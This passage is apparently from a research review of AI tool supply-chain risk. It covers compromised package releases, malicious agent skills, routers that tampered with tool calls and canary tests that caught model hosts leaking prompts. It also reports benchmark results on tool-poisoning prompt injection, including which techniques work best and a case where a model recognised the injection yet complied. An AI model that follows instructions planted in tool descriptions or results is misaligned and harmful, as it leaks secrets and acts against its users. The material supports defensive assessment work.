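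LiteLLM compared the 20 PyPI versions before the first bad one with its public source code and found no tampering. The security firm Veria Labs also reviewed the releases independently. So the product's record was apparently accurate up to the first bad version, but it didn't help predict that version because LiteLLM's developers hadn't made it.

### Harmful releases with valid attestations

After these attacks, Nx and Cline stopped using permanent tokens to publish, and LiteLLM began phasing them out. With the newer method, a project's build system proves its identity to the registry with a short-lived key, so there is no permanent token to steal. The build system can also attach a provenance attestation to each release. TanStack, a collection of libraries for building web applications, was already publishing this way when an attacker struck in May 2026.

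InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker released 84 harmful versions in six minutes. As at Cline, the attacker got in through temporary storage that several automated jobs shared. traeai's *Postmortem*, a summary of TanStack's own account, adds that the attacker's code took a short-lived key from the build system's memory during a job, and that the attacker stole no npm tokens.

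The harmful packages therefore came through TanStack's genuine release system and carried valid attestations. *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, an analysis by the security company CybelAngel, calls this the first documented case of its kind on npm. The attestations were correct, since TanStack's system had produced the packages. An attestation identifies where a package comes from, but it can't show whether an attacker has interfered with the system that built it. A user who refused every recent Nx version without an attestation would have avoided the Nx attack, but the same rule would have let the TanStack packages through.

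One of the affected packages has more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to CybelAngel. The harmful versions stole passwords and keys and tried to spread to other projects. The technology site devtake says an outside researcher reported them about 20 minutes after they appeared, and that TanStack had no alerts for unexpected releases of its own packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* counts over 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages in the wider May campaign, including one that developers use to call models from Mistral, a French AI company.

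Short-lived keys were still an improvement, because a token like the one Cline forgot to delete would have expired long before anyone used it. But they didn't protect a build system that outsiders could tamper with. Nx now requires a person to approve each release, and Cline no longer lets its publishing jobs use shared temporary storage. Cline's change addresses the weakness at TanStack more directly, while Nx's would help only if the approver noticed something wrong.

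### What the records contained

The table lists what a user could have found out before each attack and what that information left out.

| Case | Record before the attack | What the record left out | How long the harmful version went unnoticed or stayed available |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Fifteen working versions in two days, and a developer with 31 other packages | The package had no connection with Postmark | Less than two weeks until discovery |
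| Paperclip skills | Six days as exact copies of real skills, with many installs | The publisher was not Paperclip | Three weeks until discovery |
| Nx | SOC 2 audits, compulsory reviews, attestations on recent versions | A flaw that the team had added five days before the harmful release | Four hours until removal |
| Cline | No known harmful release | A private report that went unanswered for 39 days | Eight hours until a corrected version |
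| LiteLLM | SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification, and at least 20 clean versions | An unpinned scanner that could read publishing passwords | 40 minutes until PyPI blocked it |
| TanStack | Millions of users and valid attestations | Storage through which outsiders could tamper with releases | 20 minutes until the first report |

Users of postmark-mcp and the copied Paperclip skills could have protected themselves by checking who had published them, because in both cases much of the good reputation belonged to someone else. The check would not have helped in the other four attacks, because the harmful versions appeared under the real provider's name.

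Testing the product would not have prevented those four attacks either, because the weakness was in how each project built and published its software. LiteLLM's earlier versions could have passed any number of tests without revealing it. Testers would have had to attack the release system itself. At Nx and Cline, outsiders found the flaw and warned of it before the attacker used it, but Nx's repair was incomplete, and Cline took more than five weeks to respond and then missed a token. In these two cases, the provider's handling of reports would have been a better guide to the risk than the number of serious flaws on its public record.

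The six cases are stronger evidence against relying on popularity, certificates and time in use than against relying on four years of clean adversarial evaluations. Nx had audits and LiteLLM had certificates, but neither they nor Cline mention earlier penetration tests or red-team exercises in their accounts of the attacks, though such tests may have taken place. Cline and LiteLLM brought in outside security firms to examine their release systems after the attacks.

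### Why case reports can't give a rate

All six cases are here because something failed, so they are useful for learning how attacks happen but nearly useless for judging how much a good record lowers the risk. Suppose that in one year, five of 1,000 tools with long clean records do serious harm, as do 50 of 1,000 tools with no record. The tools with clean records would then be a tenth as likely to do serious harm, and the office should take a clean record seriously. But someone who read only about the five failures would learn that each tool had a clean record before it caused harm, and would have learned the same thing if the tools without a record had been just as safe.

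The cases that become public are also an uneven sample of all failures. Attackers gain more from a package with millions of users, and more people might notice a problem with it. Companies like Nx and Cline have staff who can investigate an attack and a reputation to repair, so they publish long accounts of what happened. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted the package and didn't answer Koi's questions. A tool with a dozen users could turn malicious without anyone reporting it. Case reports therefore probably make well-known providers look worse relative to obscure ones than they are.

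The times in the table, which range from 20 minutes to three weeks, have a similar bias because they come only from attacks that someone noticed. The Nx attacker posted stolen passwords in public, and the TanStack attacker released 84 versions in six minutes, so it isn't surprising that people noticed quickly. An attacker who took a few documents a month could still be undetected.

All six tools were also files that users downloaded, which made discovery easier because a researcher could compare a new version with the old one and find the changed line. Researchers have no such file for remote tools, so case reports probably miss more of the attacks that use them.

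To estimate how often tools with good records do harm, researchers would need to choose a set of tools before knowing which were harmful, then check them all and count the harmless ones too.

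## Surveys of tool marketplaces and tests of live providers

In several studies from 2026, researchers checked all the skills in a marketplace, or a large batch of hosted services, for harmful ones. The marketplace surveys give a base rate, the share of tools that are malicious regardless of provider. None of the studies sorted tools by the provider's record, so they can't directly show how much a good record lowers the risk. They do show which kinds of attack are common, and how long a service can look clean while someone steals its customers' data.

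### How many skills are malicious

ClawHub is a marketplace for skills that work with OpenClaw, the AI agent that the altered Cline release installed. In early February 2026 Koi audited the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. The Hacker News reports that 335 of them used the same trick. Each looked like a useful skill, such as a tool for summarising YouTube videos, but its instructions told the user to install another program first. On a Mac, that program was Atomic Stealer, malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency and that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

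The 12% therefore mostly reflects the single campaign behind those 335 skills. Of the other 2,522 skills, only six were malicious, or about 0.24%. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, so one group could publish enough malicious skills to change the marketplace's rate within days. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that by 16 February ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills and the number of malicious ones had risen to 824, or about 8%.

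Other security companies studied ClawHub around the same time and got quite different results. Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first few weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports only 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand. Obot's *The New Supply Chain Frontier* attributes this audit to the security company Snyk and says it covered 3,984 skills, which makes the confirmed share about 1.9%. The real share may well have been higher, because the authors didn't have time to review every skill their scanner flagged. On the other hand, they counted copies of the same skill separately.

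Describing flawed skills as malicious can make the problem look much larger. Obot also mentions 1,467 "malicious payloads" in the Snyk audit. That is roughly 36% of the 3,984 skills audited, which matches the flaw rate Obot gives, so the number probably includes skills with any security flaw, even honest mistakes.

Larger surveys found lower rates. Palmer (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that the antivirus company ESET studied 900,000 skills, blocked over 3,000 as malicious and considered more than 25,000 suspicious. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026, before the ClawHub campaign became public, and confirmed 157 as malicious.

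| Survey | Skills covered | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 12% |
| Koi, mid-February | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | About 8% |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 3,984, mostly on ClawHub | 76 | At least 1.9% |
| ESET, reported by Palmer | 900,000 in public repositories | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 in two catalogues | 157 | At least 0.16% |

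Security companies sell protection against malicious tools, so they gain when the problem looks large. This probably affects which numbers they publicise, but it doesn't explain most of the variation in reported rates, since ESET, a security company, reported one of the lowest. The choice of marketplace and month seems to matter more. Outside large campaigns, a base rate of a few malicious skills per thousand fits most of these results.

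The rates also depend on whether one counts skills or publishers. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, includes 703 from 50 ClawHub accounts, an average of 14 each. Liu and colleagues trace 54% of their confirmed cases to a single attacker, who copied the names of well-known brands. If honest publishers typically upload fewer than 14 skills, the share of publishers who are malicious is lower than the share of skills that are malicious. The publisher share would be more useful to someone who judges tools by their provider, but it is harder to measure because one attacker can open many accounts.

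These surveys also count listings rather than installations. One malicious skill that thousands of people install could expose more users than hundreds that almost nobody installs. *MalSkillBench* notes that attackers most often impersonate the most popular skills, so users who search for a familiar name may be at more risk than the overall share of malicious listings suggests.

### How researchers decide that a skill is malicious

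A program that reads a password may be stealing it or logging in as the user asked. Scanners struggle to tell the difference, so a survey's result depends heavily on what happens after the first scan.

Liu and colleagues collected skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two community catalogues that list skills stored on GitHub, and checked them in three stages. First, they searched every skill's text and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to help with the text, and found 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated environment that contained fake passwords and recorded which files it opened and which computers it contacted. Of these candidates, 762 did something suspicious. Finally, two researchers reviewed the 762 separately and counted a skill as malicious only if both rated it at least "probable". They agreed 94.5% of the time.

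One of the 157 confirmed skills was a calculator that gave an attacker control of the user's computer. Another, named "email", sent the attacker a blind copy of every message, as postmark-mcp did.

Fewer than 4% of the original candidates were confirmed as attacks, so a count of flagged skills can be very misleading. Liu and colleagues cite earlier scans that flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky and 10.7% as critical. Their own method raised few false alarms in a test on 300 skills with known answers, where 99.6% of the skills it flagged as malicious were malicious.

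The test is much more likely to miss attacks. Each candidate ran for at most 60 seconds at a time, and a harmful skill can stay inactive for longer than that. The researchers therefore examined 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. About 2% were attacks that needed several sessions, and 93% contained triggers that had not activated during the test. If the sample is typical, about 80 more skills were attacks, which would raise the base rate from 0.16% to 0.24%. If every inactive trigger was also malicious, the rate would be about 4%. Both estimates exclude any attacks among the 94,093 skills that matched none of the patterns, because the researchers never ran those.

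The catalogues removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them, and the researchers treat this as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious. The removals seem to be weaker evidence than that, because catalogue operators have little reason to keep a skill that researchers have called malware.

Another academic project, *MalSkills* (2026), scanned seven registries with its own detector. It flagged 620 skills, and a manual review confirmed 400 of them, so about a third were false alarms. Of the confirmed skills, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that claimed to have security checks. ClawHub, for example, used its own moderation system and VirusTotal, a service that checks files for known malware. Passing a marketplace's scan is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

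Stricter scanning would catch more of these skills but reject more harmless ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) combines 13 public collections into 9,740 distinct skills and tests detectors on them. Detectors trained on examples caught most malicious skills but flagged many harmless ones that looked unfamiliar. Ready-made scanners raised fewer false alarms but missed far more attacks. The same check could therefore reject an unusual but harmless tool and pass a well-disguised malicious one.

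A survey that takes a single snapshot of a marketplace misses malicious skills that have already been removed, and marketplaces often delete these soon after someone reports them. *MalSkillBench* had to recover many of its malicious skills from the edit history of the marketplace's files. A snapshot also misses skills that turn malicious later, as the copied Paperclip skills did.

### How many bad tools start out bad

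*Plug and Pray*, a November 2026 report by the security company OX Security, gives some idea of how often tools change. Infosecurity Magazine summarises the results. Between July and October 2026, OX Security analysed 542,207 components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills. Many of its percentages describe only the components it flagged, so they show what suspicious tools look like rather than how common they are.

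Infosecurity Magazine reports that 82% were malicious in the first version OX Security observed, but doesn't specify 82% of what. It can't be all MCP servers, since that would make most of them malicious, so it is presumably either the flagged servers or the flagged components from all four sources.

On either reading, most bad tools were already bad when OX Security first saw them. But all six tools in the case reports were harmless at first, so the best-known attacks don't show what a typical attack looks like.

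Even a short clean history can screen out many bad tools. Suppose the office installs a tool only if someone competent has examined an earlier version and found nothing wrong. About 82 of every 100 bad tools would already have been bad in that version, so the check could have caught them. Most of the benefit comes from this first good check. Another three years of clean tests would add little protection against an attacker who would have failed the first one. Those tests might help with the other 18 tools, but these include honest projects that attackers took over.

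The history has to include a real check, though, and not just time in a catalogue.

The 82% may also be too high. OX Security began observing in July, so a tool that turned malicious in May would count as malicious from the start. Its study lasted only four months, so a tool that turns malicious next year would have counted as harmless. If the office plans to use its lookup tool for several years, late changes will matter more than the 82% suggests.

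OX Security found an owner for the source code of 93% of npm packages but only 70% of MCP servers. Users can't check the provider's track record for the other 30% of MCP servers.

Infosecurity Magazine also reports that 67%, apparently of MCP servers, ran on publisher-controlled infrastructure. Outsiders can't check the code on such a server, so OX Security's scan could have missed harmful code behind a harmless description.

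Researchers also disagree about how malicious skills usually work. OX Security found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 26% of flagged skills, and it found no code that runs during installation. *MalSkillBench* found that most real attacks used code, while Liu and colleagues found 84% of the harmful elements in the written instructions. These results may conflict less than they seem, because a sentence telling an agent to download and run a program could count as either text or code.

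### Routers that altered tool calls

Researchers can test a remote service by sending it requests and checking what it does with them. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) did this with routers, which pass an agent's requests to one of several model hosts. According to *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), the team bought access to 28 paid routers through online shops such as Taobao and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

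Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that one paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls. *The Cost of Proxies* adds that 17 routers touched fake Amazon cloud keys the researchers had planted, and one moved cryptocurrency out of a wallet the researchers controlled.

About 2% of the routers altered tool calls, a higher rate than the large surveys found for malicious skills. But these were cheap or free resellers, so the result is weak evidence about established companies. The sample is also too small to show whether paid routers are safer. Only one of the 28 paid routers altered tool calls, so the true rate for paid routers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 18%. The test would also have missed routers that began attacking later.

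### Two million prompts with planted secrets

Customers can use bait that security engineers call a canary token to detect theft by a model host whose systems they can't inspect. For example, the office could put a fake cloud key in one document and send it to one host in a single request. If someone tries to use the key three weeks later, they must have seen that request.

Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, tested AI services on a large scale between July and November 2026. A team led by its chief research officer, HD Moore, sent the services nearly two million prompts containing unique links and fake credentials, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* adds that each secret went to only one provider in one request.

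The bait showed that attackers had broken into at least three model hosts, the first in mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

In the largest of the three breaches, the attacker took a couple of hundred fake Amazon keys that Dragos had sent during a few short periods in late October. The stolen data included every request Dragos sent in those periods, even some that the host had rejected before a model ran, which suggests that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived. The attacker tried some keys within hours and used them to make tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's services. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, so the attacker almost certainly has those as well.

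The three breaches may not be separate events. One attacker appears to have broken into two of the hosts, since someone used secrets from both on the same rented server.

Before Dragos contacted them, none of the three hosts knew of a breach. A red-team exercise aimed at the model would have missed the largest breach, because the attacker copied requests before they reached the model. Customers also had little chance of noticing. A host can therefore seem secure only because nobody has checked in the right place, and several more months of ordinary use would not have made these three any safer.

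Dragos found that some sellers on an online marketplace for running AI models collected customers' prompts without having to break in. They attracted customers with the lowest prices and switched on logging. One seller, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. To trace leaks, the researchers sent identical requests containing planted secrets to the same model through different resellers and tracked which routes led to someone using them.

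One fake key reached the marketplace through a router whose operator was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. The operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it could not identify. So a user who checks a provider's record may be checking only the first of several companies that receive the data.

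### Requests that providers had promised not to keep

OpenRouter is a large router that connects customers to many model hosts. Customers can restrict their requests to hosts with a zero data retention policy, which OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* defines as not storing the customer's data for any period of time. OpenRouter takes the retention policies it lists from each host's own terms, so the zero-retention label is based on the host's promise rather than a test.

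Some of the requests that attackers stole from the three hosts had this setting switched on. The hosts may still have kept their promise not to store those requests, because an attacker can copy requests as they arrive.

Dragos reports that between July and October, someone or something at an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the secret links in more than half of the test prompts sent to the lab's models. The share was about two-thirds for prompts marked for no data collection or zero retention. The same thing happened when Dragos sent prompts to US hosts that resold the lab's models, so choosing an American company did not keep the data away from the lab.

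An automatic system could open a link while handling a request, so a link opened straight away doesn't prove that anyone stored the prompt. In one case, however, a secret link from a prompt appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of the prompt.

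The method rarely gives a false alarm that someone read a prompt, since nobody could guess the secrets. But it detects only readers who use the bait. A thief who collected business contracts and ignored every link and key would go undetected, so the hosts where Dragos saw nothing suspicious may also have leaks. The press accounts give the number of prompts but not the number of hosts, so the three breaches can't be used to calculate a base rate for model hosts.

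Dragos, like the companies that scan marketplaces, sells security services and benefits from alarming results. In this case, though, the providers' own accounts support much of what it found.

### How OpenRouter responded

In late November, OpenRouter removed three providers and notified customers whose data might have leaked. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the individual addresses where hosts offer models. Network Security Magazine notes that some of these withdrawals were precautions. OpenRouter said nobody had broken into its own systems.

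ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts*, which cites OpenRouter's statement, names the removed providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita. IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* gives the same names and dates of exposure. The providers described three different failures:

- Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed one of its access credentials on GitHub, which let an outsider download samples of prompts stored in June and July.
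- Phala said that an attacker had broken into a server that handled requests for one model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November.
- Novita said that a configuration error had sent some requests to the official service of the model's maker, MiniMax, from 28 May to 11 November.

These may not be the three companies Dragos found to be compromised, because Novita describes its own mistake, not a break-in. A fourth provider, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models while it completed security tests.

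The response seems sensible, particularly because OpenRouter will now require endpoints to pass validation before they regain the zero-retention label. It is also adopting Dragos's canary method to check where hosts forward requests. This gives customers better evidence than a provider's terms of service, though a canary test will reveal a mistake like Novita's only if whoever receives the requests opens a link or tries a key.

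## Laboratory experiments with poisoned tools

Marketplace surveys estimate how many tools are malicious. In a laboratory experiment, researchers poison a tool themselves and measure how often the attack succeeds against an agent. A success rate of 20% therefore means that a fifth of the attacks work once an agent has connected to a malicious tool, not that a fifth of tools are dangerous.

The results mainly concern the model's provider. Researchers can run the same attacks on several of that provider's models to see whether a good result carries over from one to the next.

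### A test across frameworks and models

Developers often build agents with a framework, a software kit that connects a model to its tools. Shaikh and Montaruli paired each of 18 models with 11 frameworks and with OpenAI's interface alone. They ran each combination through 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 tests.

In each test, the agent had access to two MCP servers. One was benign and had five tools for handling files and exchanging data with web addresses. The other was malicious, with planted instructions in the text of its tools. The researchers put a fake secret in the agent's workspace, gave the agent a harmless request, and watched whether the malicious text led it to open the secret file or contact an address that stood in for the attacker's. A separate server at that address logged whatever arrived, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the agent's records.

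The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 tests that produced a result, or 22.9%. The other 505 tests ended in errors or couldn't run. The measurement seems reliable. In a second full run, the overall rate differed by only 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5% of the individual tests had the same result. The researchers also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

Instructions hidden in invisible characters never succeeded, while attacks on the arguments of a tool call succeeded 52% of the time. Scenarios that combined a language other than English with a false compliance rule succeeded 66% of the time, so a model that had passed tests only in English could look safer than it was.

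### What counts as a successful attack

Shaikh and Montaruli sorted the 2,113 successes by the strength of the evidence.

| Evidence | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The secret arrived at the attacker's address | 255 | 12.1% |
| The agent contacted the address, but the secret did not arrive | 487 | 23.0% |
| The agent made a harmful call, but nothing reached the address | 1,371 | 64.9% |

The last group is so large mainly because of how the test worked. In 1,067 cases, the agent put the attacker's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. These tools were dummies that recorded the call and returned a made-up result without sending anything on. In another 290 cases, the agent opened the secret file, which involves no network traffic. In the remaining 14 cases, it used a tool that the scenario had ruled out.

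The 12.1% may therefore understate how often a real attacker could steal the secret. A real malicious server would receive whatever the agent put in a call to its tools and wouldn't need a second address. If all 1,067 of those calls had contained the secret, an attacker would have stolen it in about 14% of the tests. If none had, the figure would be 2.8% (the 255 confirmed thefts as a share of all tests with a result). Both are well below the overall success rate of 22.9%.

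*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) ran real tools, so Shaikh and Montaruli aren't quite right to say that earlier benchmarks measured only whether a model tried to comply.

A poor definition of a successful attack can also make harmless behaviour look like an attack. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, audited their own earlier experiment and found that their scoring program took into account whether a tool was poisoned, so an agent that did exactly what the user had authorised could count as compromised. They reclassified 58 recorded attacks as ordinary completed tasks, which left three real transfers of protected data and one case of unauthorised forwarding. They also found that the experiment's 10,200 runs repeated only 180 different requests.

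### Little protection from the frameworks

Nine of the twelve set-ups that Shaikh and Montaruli tested had nearly the same success rate, from 23.4% to 26.1%. Since none of the twelve had a deliberate defence, the three exceptions appear to be accidents of design:

- Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the scenarios before the model saw them.
- AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the model asked for.
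- smolagents (34.4%) presents tools to the model as program code, which seems to make planted instructions more effective.

A developer who chose AG2 for its low rate would be relying on a side effect that a different configuration could remove.

Across the nine set-ups with similar averages, the success rate against Meta's Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points, so the framework can matter a lot for a particular model. Its overall effect still seems small. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites a separate safety study in which the software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variation in results.

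Finished applications may differ more than frameworks do, because they add their own instructions, warnings and limits on file access. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four attacks on seven applications in November 2025. Claude Desktop and Continue blocked an attempt to read private files, while Claude Code only partly prevented it, even though all three ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The coding tool Cursor failed all four tests, though it ran a different mix of models. Five of the seven applications did not check tool descriptions for suspicious content when a tool was added.

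Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Their experiment can't show this, because they used the same model in most of the applications. Some of the protection was also accidental. Claude Code passed the test for deceptive links only because it ran in a text terminal that couldn't create them.

Framework developers mostly don't consider themselves responsible for poisoned tools. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported the issue in Microsoft's AutoGen framework, Microsoft replied that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. The company behind Haystack expects users to vet servers as they would any other outside service. That would leave the office to vet the lookup provider, and the provider's record might be most of the evidence it had.

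A framework could add some protection with a simple scanner. Shaikh and Montaruli built one that looks for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length in tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and raised false alarms on nine of 125 harmless descriptions. It missed attacks that arrived in a tool's results, as well as many that read like ordinary policy statements.

### Results by model provider

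The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework. The table groups Shaikh and Montaruli's results by the company that made each model.

| Provider | Attack success rate by model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5: 14.5%; Haiku 4.5: 12.5%; Sonnet 5: 1.9%; Opus 4.8: 1.5%; Fable 5: 0.4% |
| Mistral | Large 2: 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B: 34.3%; Large 3: 43.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B: 38.1% |
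| DeepSeek | R1: 3.6%; V3.2: 44.0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B: 4.1% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5: 24.3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B: 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro: 49.7% |

Anthropic's Sonnet line improved from 14.5% to 1.9% in one generation, while Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as its predecessor, so a provider's past score may not carry over to its next model. If the office had relied on the older results, it would have overestimated the vulnerability of Sonnet 5 and underestimated that of Mistral Large 3.

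The provider's name still gives some indication of how a model performs, since every Anthropic model did better than every Mistral model. But it is a poor guide for OpenAI and DeepSeek, whose models differed widely from one another in the same test.

Shaikh and Montaruli think the main cause is how much each provider invests in training its models to behave safely. This is plausible, but they didn't measure that investment. They also based their scenarios on published attacks, so some models may have seen similar ones in training. That could make Anthropic's newest models look stronger here than they would against unfamiliar attacks. But exposure can't explain the whole pattern, because a newer Mistral model should have benefited in the same way.

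Some of the Anthropic models recognised the attack. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 tests and cited the poisoned description. In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 identified the attack as a prompt injection but carried it out anyway. With Fable 5, the provider's filter blocked some requests before the model produced any output, and the study counts these as errors. Counting them all as successful attacks would raise the model's attack success rate from 0.4% to 13.5%, but the lower figure is fairer because a blocked request leaks nothing.

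*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also found that newer models can be more or less vulnerable than older versions. It tested 19 models on computer tasks with malicious instructions planted in files, program output and other material. The attack success rate against Anthropic's small Haiku model fell from 18.5% for version 3 to 8.4% for version 4.5. The rate against Google's Flash-Lite rose from 17.6% for version 2.5 to 41.9% for a preview of version 3.1.

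Better models may not remove some weaknesses. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tests attacks on WebMCP, a related system that lets web pages offer tools to agents. Attacks that exploited the way pages register their tools succeeded in 94% to 100% of tests against newer models, almost the same rate as against older ones. The choice of model made more difference when the attack depended on the wording of a tool's description.

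### MCPTox and a puzzling disagreement

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built 1,348 test cases around 45 real MCP servers and tried them on 20 model configurations. They gave each model a user's request and a list of tools that included a poisoned one, then examined the call the model wrote. The average attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The researchers didn't carry out the calls, so these rates don't show what the calls would have done.

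MCPTox also defines success more narrowly. An attack succeeds only if the model uses a legitimate tool to do the harm. If the model calls the poisoned tool instead, MCPTox counts the attack as a failure because it isn't stealthy. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures. Shaikh and Montaruli count harmful calls to the attacker's tools as successes. These calls made up about half of their successes, and MCPTox would probably have scored most of them as failures.

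Despite this difference, which might be expected to lower MCPTox's rates, MCPTox reports 70.9% for DeepSeek-R1, while Shaikh and Montaruli report 3.6%. One possible explanation is that R1 could write a harmful call when asked for a single response but struggled to use tools in the working agents that Shaikh and Montaruli tested. R1's rate in their study was the same in all nine similar set-ups, while the typical model's varied by about ten percentage points. That pattern would be expected if R1 rarely called tools. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't test whether each model could complete its task without an attack, so their results can't show whether this explanation is right.

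Nguyen and colleagues report a clearer case of a misleadingly low attack success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 3.2% when another model judged the transcripts, but many of its runs had stopped early because they reached a spending limit. The researchers warn against reading the result as resistance to the attack. Automatic checks for traces of the attack, such as altered files, gave a rate of 11.4%. Before the office trusts a very low rate in a provider's record, it should ask whether the model also finished its ordinary work.

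The experiments also produced mixed results on whether more capable models are more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues found that they often were. For example, turning on step-by-step reasoning in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. *MCP Security Bench* found a similar pattern and suggested that stronger models are easier to exploit because they are better at using tools. But Anthropic's newest models as of July 2026 were highly capable and had some of the lowest attack success rates in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, so more capable models are not necessarily more vulnerable.

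### Learning from use that a tool is unsafe

An agent might try to judge a tool by using it for a while. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust No Tool* with 1,970 cases in which an agent uses a tool three times before making a more consequential call. Some of the tools are malicious, but they look the same as the benign versions from outside and do harm only when the final call meets certain hidden conditions. A judge sees what happened in the three trial uses and decides whether to allow the final call.

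The judge can fail by allowing a harmful call or by blocking a normal one. Yan and colleagues combine these errors in a score:

score = 100 − 2 × (% of harmful calls allowed) − 1.5 × (% of normal calls blocked), with a minimum of 0.

A judge scores zero if it either allows everything or blocks everything. The results for four judges show how hard it is to avoid both errors.

| Judge | Harmful calls allowed | Normal calls blocked |
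|---|---|---|
| Language model with no special training | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, given the full record | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| Trained judge, given only the final call | 4.5% | 89.0% |
| Best trained judge, given the trial uses and the final call | 4.2% | 5.0% |

The best judge was a small Mistral model that Yan and colleagues had trained on similar cases. It checked the trial uses for warnings and inconsistent results and compared them with what the final call would do. On unfamiliar kinds of tools, their method allowed 2.4% of harmful calls but blocked 25.5% of normal ones.

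An agent can therefore learn from experience with a tool, but only if that experience includes signs of a problem. In one published example, the first trial use looked normal, and the next two checks both found that data had changed unexpectedly. If a tool behaved perfectly until the attack, the judge would have no evidence against it. This seems to have been true of the early versions of postmark-mcp, which did not yet contain the harmful line.

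GPT-5.4 did better with more trial uses in a separate test of 170 cases. After one or two uses, it allowed every call, harmful or not. After three, it blocked 56% of the harmful calls and 29% of the normal ones, and its overall accuracy was highest after six. In the main experiment, however, the first use collected an ordinary response, while the third deliberately tested whether the tool behaved consistently. If the separate test followed the same order, the kind of check may have contributed as much to the improvement as the number of uses. The office might learn more from one deliberate test for misbehavior in the lookup tool than from several more weeks of ordinary searches.

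### Why the rates can't be compared

The three main experiments measure different events.

| Study | What the researchers examined | What counted as the attacker's success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and Montaruli | Agents with working tools | A harmful call, or contact with the attacker's address | 22.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | The call a model wrote, which nobody carried out | A harmful call to a legitimate tool | 36.5% |
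| Yan and colleagues | A judge's decision after three trial uses | Permission for a harmful call | 4.2% to 100%, depending on the judge |

The lower rate in the 2026 study doesn't show that agents have become safer since MCPTox, because the models, the attacks and the definition of success were all different.

The software around the model can also change the result. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in one agent program and repeated them in two others, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, with the same models and tasks. Only 102 of 456 attempts (22.4%) succeeded. Part of the drop may be chance, since an attack that works once can fail on a second try. Comparisons between models within one study are more reliable, because the models faced the same attacks under similar conditions. But even the ranking may change in different software.

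These experiments also leave out much of what could go wrong in an office. Shaikh and Montaruli focused on the theft of a planted secret, so they would have missed a tool that gave the accountant a false renewal date. Each test involved a single request, while a real assistant might use the same tool for months. The results describe the models as they were on 22–24 July 2026. Eight of the model names don't refer to a fixed version, so they may now refer to models that behave differently.

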